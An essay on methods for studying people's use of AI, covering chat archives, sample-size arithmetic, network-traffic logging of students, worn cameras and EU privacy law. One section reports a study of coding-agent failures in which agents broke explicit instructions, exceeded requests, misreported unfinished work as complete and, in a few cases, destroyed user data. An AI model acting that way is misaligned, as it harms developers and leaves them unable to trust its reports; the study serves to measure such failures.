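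People may also be more likely to ask a chatbot than a person to make a decision for them. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision with either an AI or what they believed was another participant. Oracle requests, which ask for a decision rather than a discussion, made up 20 percent of the messages to the AI and 11 percent of those to the supposed human. The supposed human was also an AI, playing a part, so its style of reply may account for some of the gap.

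Few people would let a researcher watch them ask a chatbot for personal advice. They may be asking about an affair, a symptom or a debt that they haven't mentioned to their family, and the conversation will contain other people's secrets as well as their own. They may also ask at midnight, on a phone, with no warning, when an observer is unlikely to be there. And an observer who sees signs of suicidal thoughts or abuse has to act on them.

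An observer would also change people's behaviour more directly than in an office. Some people turn to a chatbot because they feel unable to ask anyone else. With a sympathetic researcher in the room, they may ask the researcher instead.

A more realistic approach would be to interview people a few days after a conversation, with the transcript in front of them, and ask what they did next and whom they told. Sharma and colleagues recommend adding user interviews to their kind of analysis. The researcher would still rely on the user's word, but about one recent decision rather than a habit of many years. If the decision involved a message, the user could show what they actually sent.

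## Large archives of conversations, and the arithmetic of small samples

Tens of thousands of people have shared their chatbot conversations with researchers. Archives of these conversations are the strongest alternative to field observation. They don't depend on anyone's memory, they include what people ask at night, and the largest contain events so rare that an observer could wait years to see one.

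### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Rutgers University's *A year of what people ask AI* draws on an opt-in panel in the United States. Between July 2025 and June 2026, 73,852 panelists gave researchers access to their ChatGPT conversations. The published figures cover only adults, with 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 people, or about 52 per person.

"Opt-in" means the panelists chose to take part, so they aren't a random sample of Americans or of ChatGPT users. A smaller project in four other countries, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), recruited its participants through Clickworker, a website for small paid jobs. Software on each person's device removed names and contact details before the upload, but it couldn't reliably remove mentions of workplaces, life events or other people. People who don't want to share their chat history can decline to join such a study, just as they can refuse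 an observer.

A language model read the person's side of each American conversation and picked the main subject from a list of 28. Health was the most common, at 10.2 percent of conversations. About 7.8 percent involved politics, government or law, and in just over half of these, people were asking about their own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers did. Health questions peaked at about one conversation in eight, around 5 and 6 a.m.

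With so much data, a figure like 10.2 percent has little sampling error. Even if each adult counted as a single observation, the 95 percent margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.102 × 0.898 / 65,689), or about 0.2 percentage points. Yet a second report from Rutgers University puts health at 22 percent of conversations. That report used a classifier to check every conversation for health content, and it counted emotional support as health. Emotional support accounts for a fifth of the 22 percent, so removing it would still leave nearly 18 percent. The definition of a "health conversation" therefore matters far more than sampling error, and a larger sample would not settle which definition is right.

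### Work messages and coding agents

OpenAI already holds its users' messages, so it can study them without recruiting a panel. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed over 800,000 work-related messages from US users to find out how often people use ChatGPT for tasks that belong to another occupation. The users had given their role when they signed up for a business account, though the messages came from their individual accounts.

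A language model matched each message to a work activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It could also read up to nine earlier messages from the same conversation for context. The researchers, who never read any of the messages, then compared the activity with the user's stated occupation.

By this method, 61.5 percent of messages involved generic work such as writing emails, 21.8 percent involved the user's own occupation and 16.8 percent involved another occupation. Of the non-generic messages, 43.5 percent involved another occupation. That share was 75 percent for designers and 77 percent for customer experience staff.

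OpenAI's announcement, *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), concludes that much of this use comes from people expanding their roles. That conclusion goes beyond the data. A designer who asks for help writing an advertisement may have been writing them for ten years, even if O*NET doesn't list that task under design. Chin and Richmond acknowledge that they can't tell how the same people would have divided their work without AI.

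Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for failures in 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects. About 14,800 came from developers who had saved their chat histories in public projects, and the rest from developers who had agreed to public logging. The researchers counted a failure only if the developer objected to something the agent had done.

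A language model first flagged 29,896 possible failures. A second pass removed nearly half of them, often because the model had flagged something that hadn't bothered the developer. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93 percent of that sample genuine. The failures fell into seven main types, and some fit more than one, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100 percent.

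| What the agent did | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a small database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when asked to divide a list into pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Confirmed that a job was finished, though the feature failed when the developer tried it |
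| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed a problem | 11.6% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the code |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed the shape of the slides when asked why one was landscape |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | Joined two commands with a symbol the system didn't accept |

Nine in ten failures only made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust. In 11 cases the damage was hard to reverse, including one in which an agent's changes to a login system destroyed user data. The archive also showed that failures per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but that a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or misreporting their work. Huang's team, which watched 13 developers for 45 minutes each, could not have seen either trend.

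### What never reaches the log

In an invented example, a mother types at 5:30 a.m. that her four-year-old has a temperature of 102 and asks whether that is dangerous. An analyst would have the time, the subject and ChatGPT's answer. The log wouldn't show that she is asking because her shift starts at seven and she has to decide whether to call in sick, or that her own mother is beside her, insisting that the child needs a doctor. After reading the answer, she gives the child some medicine and goes to work. She most needed someone to look after the child, but she never typed that because she didn't think of it as a question for a chatbot.

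A good answer can depend on why the user asked the question. In one of the coding sessions, a developer asked why slide 2 was landscape. The agent took this as a complaint and made the slides squarer, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The analysts know this only because the developer objected. If the developer had quietly changed the slides back, the log would have appeared to show a completed request.

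In OpenAI's study, among users who sent a typical number of messages, 18.9 percent of messages crossed into another occupation in workspaces of two to five accounts, compared with 16.3 percent in those with more than 100. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small firms may have no specialist to ask. That is plausible, but the messages again can't show whether an analyst was at the next desk, on holiday or too busy to help, which an observer could find out in a morning.

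Logs also show little of what people did with an answer. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 conversations in which people sought advice on buying something. In 52 of them the assistant offered options, places to buy or conditional preferences, but only 18 contained a later message about the same purchase, and none showed whether the person bought anything. Researchers can fill part of this gap by linking conversations to other records. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) linked the AI conversations of an opt-in panel to the members' later searches and browsing, with their consent. The researchers warn that the combined data are more sensitive than either kind alone.

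Conversation archives can miss the checking people do elsewhere, so an analyst may underestimate how careful people are. In the American panel, users asked ChatGPT for evidence in 0.22 percent of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36 percent. But *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) surveyed people about why they verify AI answers, and 58.5 percent said they wanted to be sure of the facts themselves, while 52.2 percent said they checked before passing something on.

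The survey answers may flatter the respondents, and they covered more than politics. Still, people may check answers outside the chat. In a pilot for *The Decision to Verify* (2026), researchers put a web search button beside the questions, but participants ignored it and used Google. The researchers then built a browser extension to record which pages people visited. An observer would have seen participants open a second tab, which a chat log would not have recorded.

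Tang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their count, which leaves out any failure that a developer fixed without comment. Small coding errors are among the easiest to fix that way. They report that faulty code accounted for 22.9 percent of failures in code editor sessions but 8.5 percent on the command line, where people often hand over broader tasks. Agents may write fewer bugs there, or developers may see less of the code and so have less to object to.

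Even when a developer complained, the researchers couldn't establish the cause in 27 percent of cases. That share was about half for faulty code and misreported work. In 91 percent of all cases, the session didn't show whether anyone resolved the problem.

### How many people an observer would have to watch

Logs still have one advantage that no observer can match. Suppose a share *p* of users have a certain problem while someone is watching. The chance that one randomly chosen user doesn't have it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* independent users has it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing the problem at least once is therefore:

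1 − (1 − p)^n

If 31 percent of users have a problem, the chance that at least one of five users will have it is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84 percent. This is the usual argument for testing software with only five people. The 31 percent figure comes from the usability researchers Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer, who in 1993 averaged the results of several software projects.

| Share of users with the problem | Chance of seeing it with 5 users | With 13 users | With 20 users | Users needed for a 95% chance |
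|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99% | More than 99% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 75% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 12% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.15% | 0.7% | 2% | 3% | 1,996 |

An average of 31 percent can combine very common problems with very rare ones. If half of a product's problems each affect 60 percent of users and the other half each affect 2 percent, the average is still 31 percent. Five users will then reveal nearly all of the common problems but fewer than a tenth of the rare ones. That is about 54 percent of all the problems, compared with 84 percent if every problem affected 31 percent of users.

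The bottom row applies to one of the most serious risks. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was more than a million people. A researcher who followed 20 randomly chosen users for a week would have about a 3 percent chance of including at least one of them. To have a 95 percent chance, the researcher would need about 2,000 users. In practice the number would be higher, because someone in that state may well refuse to take part or avoid the subject while being watched.

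The worst coding failures, the 11 that were hard to reverse, occurred in at most 11 of 20,574 sessions. Someone who watched 100 sessions chosen at random would have roughly a 5 percent chance of seeing one.

Seeing nothing also proves less than it may seem to. Suppose none of the 13 developers Huang's team watched did some particular thing. To find how common it could still be, set the chance of missing it in all 13 at 5 percent:

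(1 − p)^13 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The behaviour could therefore occur in about 21 percent of the population and still have a one-in-twenty chance of not appearing in a sample of 13. For larger samples, this share is approximately 3 divided by *n*, the sample size. The approximation gives 3 percent for 100 people and 23 percent for 13, which is slightly too high.

Small samples from logs have the same limitation. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) searched ChatGPT's first replies to 56 people who had clearly said they wanted to buy something. None contained the researchers' chosen phrases for carrying out a transaction, and the paper gives an upper limit of 6.4 percent for the true rate. That limit comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5 percent chance of missing the behaviour. On that stricter standard, the limit for 13 people would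 be about 25 percent.

### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that participants are independent, but researchers often find them through friends or a single employer. Suppose an observer watches 20 people from four teams, and everyone in a team has learned the same way of using AI. The observer has then sampled only four independent cases, so the chance of seeing a habit that occurs in a tenth of teams is 34 percent instead of 88 percent. Real teams aren't that uniform, so the true figure would usually fall between the two. This is a concern for the studies at Atlassian and the German manufacturer, because each drew all its participants from one company.

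Watching one person for longer doesn't make up for a small sample of people. If a tenth of people do something every day and the rest never do it, 20 days with one person give only a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Long observation helps with things that most people do occasionally, such as asking for medical advice. The nine months of records from one woman's Alexa could show how her habits changed, but her thousands of exchanges are still a sample of one user.

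An observer also has to recognise a problem when it happens. If observers notice it only half the time, *p* in the formula drops from 0.31 to 0.155, and the chance of finding it with five users drops from 84 to 57 percent. If they can't recognise it, as with the wrong notice period in the contract summary, watching more users won't reveal it unless somebody reads the contracts.

### Mechanisms need cases too

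Researchers who do small studies can reply that they want to know how something happens, not how often, and one well-recorded case may be enough for that. Suchman needed only one pair of users to show that closing the wrong lid could send the copier back to an earlier instruction. The program followed fixed rules, so anyone who did the same thing in the same situation would get the same result. Watching a thousand more people would have shown how often this happened but wouldn't have explained it any better.

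This reply is right about explanation, although it's weaker for chatbots, which can give different answers to the same question. But researchers can't explain a failure they have never seen, and 20 ordinary users will almost never show them one that affects 0.15 percent of people. Researchers can also slip from "this can happen" to "users tend to do this", which is a claim that requires a count.

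It helps to choose cases deliberately, as Suchman did with her difficult copying jobs, and logs could help researchers do this for AI. Tang and colleagues have more than 4,000 failures whose cause they couldn't determine. A research team could invite developers with many such failures to be observed. If half of these developers had another during the visit, observing five would give a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one. The team couldn't learn how common these failures are from such a selected group, but the logs would already contain part of that answer.

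Selecting and watching people in this way to study suicidal planning would be unacceptable. Interviewing people who later chose to talk about the experience would be more humane.

### Categories from observation, counts from logs

Researchers can also use the two methods in the opposite order. Observers watch a small group and write down what people do, including anything that survey writers or developers had not thought to ask about. They work out what trace each behaviour would leave in a log, then use a language model to search a large archive for that trace. Some behaviours, such as reading an answer before sending it, leave no trace in the conversation, so the team would need another record to count them.

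The sessions that researchers both watched and logged are especially valuable, because there they know what happened and can measure the model's mistakes. They can then correct its count:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a model flags 10 percent of sessions for a behaviour. If it catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other sessions, the true share of sessions with the behaviour is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7 percent.

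When a behaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Among 100,000 users, a problem affecting 0.15 percent would produce 150 real cases. The same model would correctly flag 120 of them, along with nearly 5,000 people who didn't have the problem. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could substantially change its estimates of such rare conversations. Even if the model raised no false alarms in 20 observed sessions without the behaviour, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 percent, by the same reasoning as for the 13 developers.

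Tang and colleagues used much of this design but took their categories from logs. Two researchers read 100 failures and independently labelled what had gone wrong and why. They reconciled their labels and revised the categories over two more rounds. A language model then applied the categories to all 16,118 failures. On a test sample, the model matched the researchers' agreed labels 84 percent of the time for the form of the failure and 72 percent for its cause. Because the process began with complaints in a log, it could not produce a category for failures that developers fixed without complaining.

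Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic company, decided in advance to count unresolved warnings. Shadowing then helped to explain the number.

A full version for coding agents would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could shadow some developers whose sessions are already being logged, record every failure they notice, and check which ones lead to a complaint in the chat. The results could change the ranking in the table. Suppose, for illustration, that developers complain about three in four broken instructions but only one in four pieces of faulty code, because they fix the rest themselves. The 6,178 logged cases of broken instructions would then mean about 8,200 in all, and the 2,872 logged cases of faulty code about 11,500, so a company that relied on the logs alone would be working on the less common problem.

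## Students' AI use tracked through network traffic, and the price in privacy

Researchers who work with conversation archives have to handle whatever people typed, including details of their illnesses and family quarrels. In a study published in October 2025, Hu and colleagues at New York University (NYU) tried to learn how students use AI without collecting what they wrote. They used a virtual private network (VPN), which passes a device's internet traffic through an encrypted server. People often install a VPN to hide what they do online, but here the server belonged to the researchers, who logged which sites and services each device contacted.

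### Three weeks of addresses

Graduate students from an engineering course installed a standard VPN app and scanned a code that connected it to the research server. For three weeks, the server recorded the address of each site or service, the time and the amount of data. If a student opened ChatGPT, the log showed a connection to chatgpt.com and the amount of data, but not the question or the answer. Each student generated an identifier that the researchers never linked to a name. Students could replace the identifier or switch off the VPN at any time.

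Of the 160 students who completed the first survey, 118 set up the VPN on their main device. The exit survey had 121 responses, and 18 students gave interviews. Students earned course credit for keeping the VPN on long enough.

The log held 27.2 million connections from 203 devices to over 776,000 addresses, and only 4.9 percent of the connections went to AI services. The rest could include visits to a student's bank, clinic or dating site, and someone who knew the student might recognise them from the list. The researchers could have reduced this risk by discarding every address that didn't belong to an AI service before storing the data. They would have lost the 4.9 percent figure but kept nearly all their findings about AI.

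### Short sessions and a surge in exam week

Of the 203 devices, 180 contacted at least one AI service. Traffic peaked between 3 and 4 p.m., stayed high from 6 to 9 p.m. and rose slightly again around 1 a.m. Most sessions lasted only a few minutes. The researchers counted a session as over after five minutes without contact, but elsewhere the paper gives the gap as ten minutes, so the exact session lengths are uncertain.

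Google traffic was hard to classify because Google now puts summaries written by its Gemini model into ordinary search results. The researchers therefore counted contact with google.com as possible Gemini use. One device made more than 80,000 such connections, compared with about 15,000 to ChatGPT. Traffic can't show whether a student read a summary or scrolled past it, and the researchers left Gemini out of their usage totals.

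In the last week of the semester, average use rose from about one hour per device per day to more than seven. That figure is hard to believe, because the paper lists total AI time, excluding Gemini, for 15 heavily used devices, and eight of them had six hours or less in the entire study. The daily average may include Google traffic, in which case part of the surge was ordinary searching. An open browser tab can also keep contacting a service while nobody is looking at it.

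The timing of the peaks is more credible than their size. *Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025) found similar peaks around deadlines and exams in the logs of one course's own AI tool. Those logs couldn't show whether students were also using ChatGPT, which tracking their traffic through a VPN would have detected.

Few of the NYU students mentioned using AI more in exam week, and Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that self-reports are unreliable. This evidence is weak because the interview topics they list are mostly about the VPN and privacy. They also kept no link between identifiers and names, so they couldn't compare what a student said with that student's traffic.

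### What students said about being logged

Twelve of the 18 students interviewed had felt uneasy at first, and ten had changed what they did online, especially in the early days. One said he would turn the VPN off before visiting a pornography site. Another worried about entering personal information. A third began searching in incognito mode, which stops a browser from keeping a history but doesn't hide the site from the VPN. The students came from a cybersecurity course and had attended a presentation on the risks and protections, so other people would probably understand the recording even less well.

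The student who had used incognito mode later forgot about the logging. Another would have kept it running "forever" in return for a daily summary of what the apps on his phone were doing. Several said they trusted the researchers because the study was academic, and one would not have accepted the same system from a company.

The course credit changed how some students behaved. One checked the connection about every two hours, another checked it first thing in the morning and last thing at night, and some left devices on for longer than usual. The researchers suggest that logging in the background disturbs people less than an observer would, but they call this an untested assumption. Interviews with 18 volunteers give some reason to doubt it, though they can't show how common these changes were in the whole group.

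### Needs and misuse in a traffic log

Network traffic might show that a student was connected to ChatGPT for four minutes at 1 a.m. on the night before an exam. The traffic would look much the same whether she was asking it to explain a proof, pasting in a question from a take-home exam, or asking if her flatmate's chest pain needed an ambulance.

Such records can show when and where people seek help. A university could learn that demand is high long after tutoring hours, or that students prefer ChatGPT to the tool it pays for. The log also covers phones and laptops together, and would record an office worker's use of a service kept hidden from an employer, as long as the worker left the VPN on.

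Misuse is much harder to detect. If a closed exam forbids all AI, a connection to ChatGPT during the exam is strong evidence of cheating. In other cases, whether a connection indicates misuse depends on the task and the rules, which students may not know. *A Systematic AI Adoption Framework for Higher Education* (2026) reports that 43.7 percent of students were unsure whether their use of AI complied with their university's policies. A traffic log can't show over-reliance either, since even a full chat log doesn't record whether someone read the answer.

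### From traffic records to a worn camera

Researchers can answer more of these questions by recording more data. The table lists five kinds of record, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Record | What researchers gain | Who or what is newly exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Which services someone contacts, when and for how long | The participant's routine and possibly every site they visit |
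| Donated summaries | The subjects and kinds of request | The participant's concerns, such as an illness or a debt |
| Full conversations | The exact question, its context and the AI's answer | People, employers and clients whom the participant describes |
| Screen recordings | Whether the participant reads, checks or pastes the answer | Anyone whose emails, messages or files appear on the screen |
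| Video from a worn camera | What the participant does away from the screen | Everyone within sight or hearing, including children and visitors |

If the student was asking about her flatmate's symptoms, a donated summary might contain only the word "health". The full conversation would include the symptoms and perhaps his name. A screen recording would show whether she read the advice to call an ambulance, but also any messages between her and his sister. Only the camera would show whether she made the call, and it would also film him in pain.

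The order isn't strict. A three-week log of every address someone visits may reveal more than a summary with a few broad labels, and some records fall in between. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) used keystroke logging in a programming course. The software recorded each paste, but not the source of text copied from outside the code editor. A screen recording could have shown that source.

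Full conversations are often enough to establish what students use AI for, without filming them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers gave some students ChatGPT accounts and used a language model to sort the conversations by purpose. Students most often wanted explanations, though they also had ChatGPT draft and edit text.

### Inside the home with research glasses

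Between 2018 and 2024, Cury, Whitworth and colleagues collected more than 1,000 hours of recordings from devices participants wore, for research commissioned by Meta and described in *Seeing It from Other Eyes*. In one study, 13 people wore Meta's Aria research glasses at home for four to six hours a day over about two weeks. Participants could describe aloud what they were doing and why, and they wrote a diary entry each evening. The narration helped researchers find the important moments without watching every recording closely.

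The main studies show what this kind of recording can add, although they weren't about chatbots. One participant, Raquel, had described backgammon on her phone as a minor part of her day. The recordings showed her playing much more often than that, in short moments of boredom that a visiting researcher would probably have missed. When the researchers asked about it, she talked about feeling stuck and lonely. Brief chatbot sessions could easily go unnoticed in the same way.

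The glasses also recorded arguments, pillow talk, and people crying or announcing divorces. The researchers saw a father in severe arm pain, which they hadn't fully understood from interviewing him. His six-month-old son, who was too young to consent, was also in the footage. Because the camera faces outward, it films other people's faces but usually not the wearer's.

Cury and colleagues obtained consent from other people in the home and barred participants from recording outdoors or in public. They also told participants not to film nudity, health records or financial documents. These rules protected people but limited what the researchers could see. A study of students under the same rules would miss any AI use in the library.

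### Secrets that aren't the participant's to share

Asking participants for consent doesn't protect the other people they mention. One participant, Mark, told the camera that he was drafting a last letter to his ex-wife. Chatbot conversations often raise this problem, because people describe a partner, a patient or a manager in detail to get useful advice. Removing names may not be enough if the text mentions a head of department who has just had twins, because that detail could still identify the person.

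The secrets may also belong to an organisation. An employee can agree to share a conversation but can't usually waive the employer's right to keep an unreleased product confidential. A lawyer who pasted a client's contract into a chatbot can't consent on the client's behalf. A research team would need the organisation's permission, or software that removes such material before it reaches them. Asking permission would make it harder to study workers who hide their AI use, and the software can miss some confidential material.

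### When a researcher finds danger

Someone reading conversations may come across suicidal thoughts, child abuse or a planned crime. European Commission guidance on ethics review (2022) advises telling participants in advance about the limits of confidentiality and about possible incidental findings, which are things researchers discover without looking for them. Participants should also know who is paying for the study and that they can withdraw themselves and their data at any time without consequences.

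BBMRI-ERIC, a European research organisation for collections of biological samples, notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies once researchers make an incidental finding but doesn't directly address how to manage it. Other laws may conflict with a researcher's wish to help. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, describes a study of domestic violence in which a legal duty of secrecy bars researchers from telling the alleged abusers about the data or passing it to the police. In other situations, particularly when a child is in danger, the law may require researchers to make a report.

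Before recording, a research team therefore has to decide who will look at the material, how soon, and whom to contact if someone is at risk. Reading a donated conversation six months later may be too late to help. Strong privacy protection can also prevent researchers from helping. If the NYU log had contained a worrying web address, the researchers would have had no name to connect it to.

### What European data protection law requires

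In the EU, researchers need a legal basis under the GDPR to record people's AI use, even if those people have agreed to take part in the study. This can be consent to the use of personal data, the public interest or the researchers' own legitimate interest, among others. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, dated April 2026, advise keeping consent to the study clearly separate from consent to the use of data, though both can go on one form. Health information needs a further justification, such as explicit consent or a specific research law. Researchers should plan for this from the start, since almost any long chat history may mention health.

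Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful if researchers have power over participants or if payment makes up a large part of participants' income. At NYU, the course instructor passed on the invitation and students earned credit. In a European version of the study, consent would be easier to defend as freely given if students could earn the same credit another way.

If the conversation identifies the flatmate, researchers normally have to tell him that they hold his data. They may not have to if they can't find him, or if telling him would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. The EDPB wants researchers to use these exceptions sparingly and, when they do, to publish information about the study, for example on a website. The student's consent doesn't cover the flatmate's health information, so the researchers would have to remove it or find another legal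 ground for keeping it.

Researchers must anonymise data if they can still answer their question with anonymous data. Otherwise, they should replace identifying details with codes where possible (pseudonymisation), and must not lead participants to think that coded data are anonymous. The NYU paper calls its logs anonymised, but the logs tracked individual devices over time. Under EU law, the team would have had to show that nobody could reasonably identify a student from the addresses. For high-risk recordings, researchers must also assess the possible harm in advance, and the EDPB advises considering participants' family and friends as well as the participants themselves.

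AI companies can't assume that the special rules for research cover studies of their own users. The EDPB factsheet *Scientific research* (2026) tells organisations to ask whether they aim to add to society's knowledge or are carrying out "purely an internal data analytics exercise".

Some of this may change, because EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for simplifying data protection rules, set out in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The governments want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations had not yet begun in late November, when Science Europe called for changes to a proposed definition of scientific research in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*.

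### Pausing, reviewing and deleting

A pause button protects people's privacy before any data reaches the researchers. The households with the Echo recorder had one, the NYU students could switch off the VPN, and the people wearing Aria glasses decided when to record. But people pause when something is private, so the missing material differs from what is recorded.

Suppose 10 percent of AI sessions concern something private, and participants pause tracking for half of those but for only 2 percent of the others. The researchers lose about 7 percent of all sessions, and private matters make up only 5.4 percent of the sessions they see, about half their true share. Recording the length of each pause would help if researchers could tell pauses from faults. At NYU, a gap could also mean that the phone had restarted or the server had gone down.

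Software on the participant's own device can analyze the text privately and send researchers only totals or labels. This would probably reduce the temptation to pause the tracking, but the software can find only what it is designed to look for. It might correctly label the student's conversation "health" but miss that she needed someone to sit with her flatmate. Researchers who never see the text also can't respond to an emergency or check the labels, as with the donated labels in the study of personal advice.

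Participants who review material before sharing it are likely to remove whatever embarrasses them, which makes their use of AI look more careful than it was. They may also overlook details that would embarrass someone else. But reviewing recordings with participants can correct a researcher's mistakes. In one of the Aria recordings, the researcher thought the stepmother of a participant called Aisha was quietly scolding her, partly in Fula, a West African language. Aisha remembered it as a fight and explained what it was about.

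Letting participants delete their data later allows them to change their minds, but it can remove the cases that matter most for studying misuse. Someone who sent an angry message written by a chatbot and regretted it has a good reason to delete the conversation. Under the GDPR, researchers who relied on consent must stop using a participant's data when that person withdraws consent, and delete the data on request unless they have another legal basis for keeping them. They can refuse some deletion requests if complying would seriously impair the research, though the EDPB says they must judge each case separately. They must also warn participants beforehand that they can't retrieve anyone's data after anonymising it.

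Researchers could estimate some of what these safeguards hide by asking students one short question after each ChatGPT session. Hu and colleagues suggest adding such questions to future traffic studies. The question could appear on the student's phone and ask what the session was for, with "something private" as a possible answer. Researchers could then count private sessions without reading them, though students who had switched off the VPN would never get the question.
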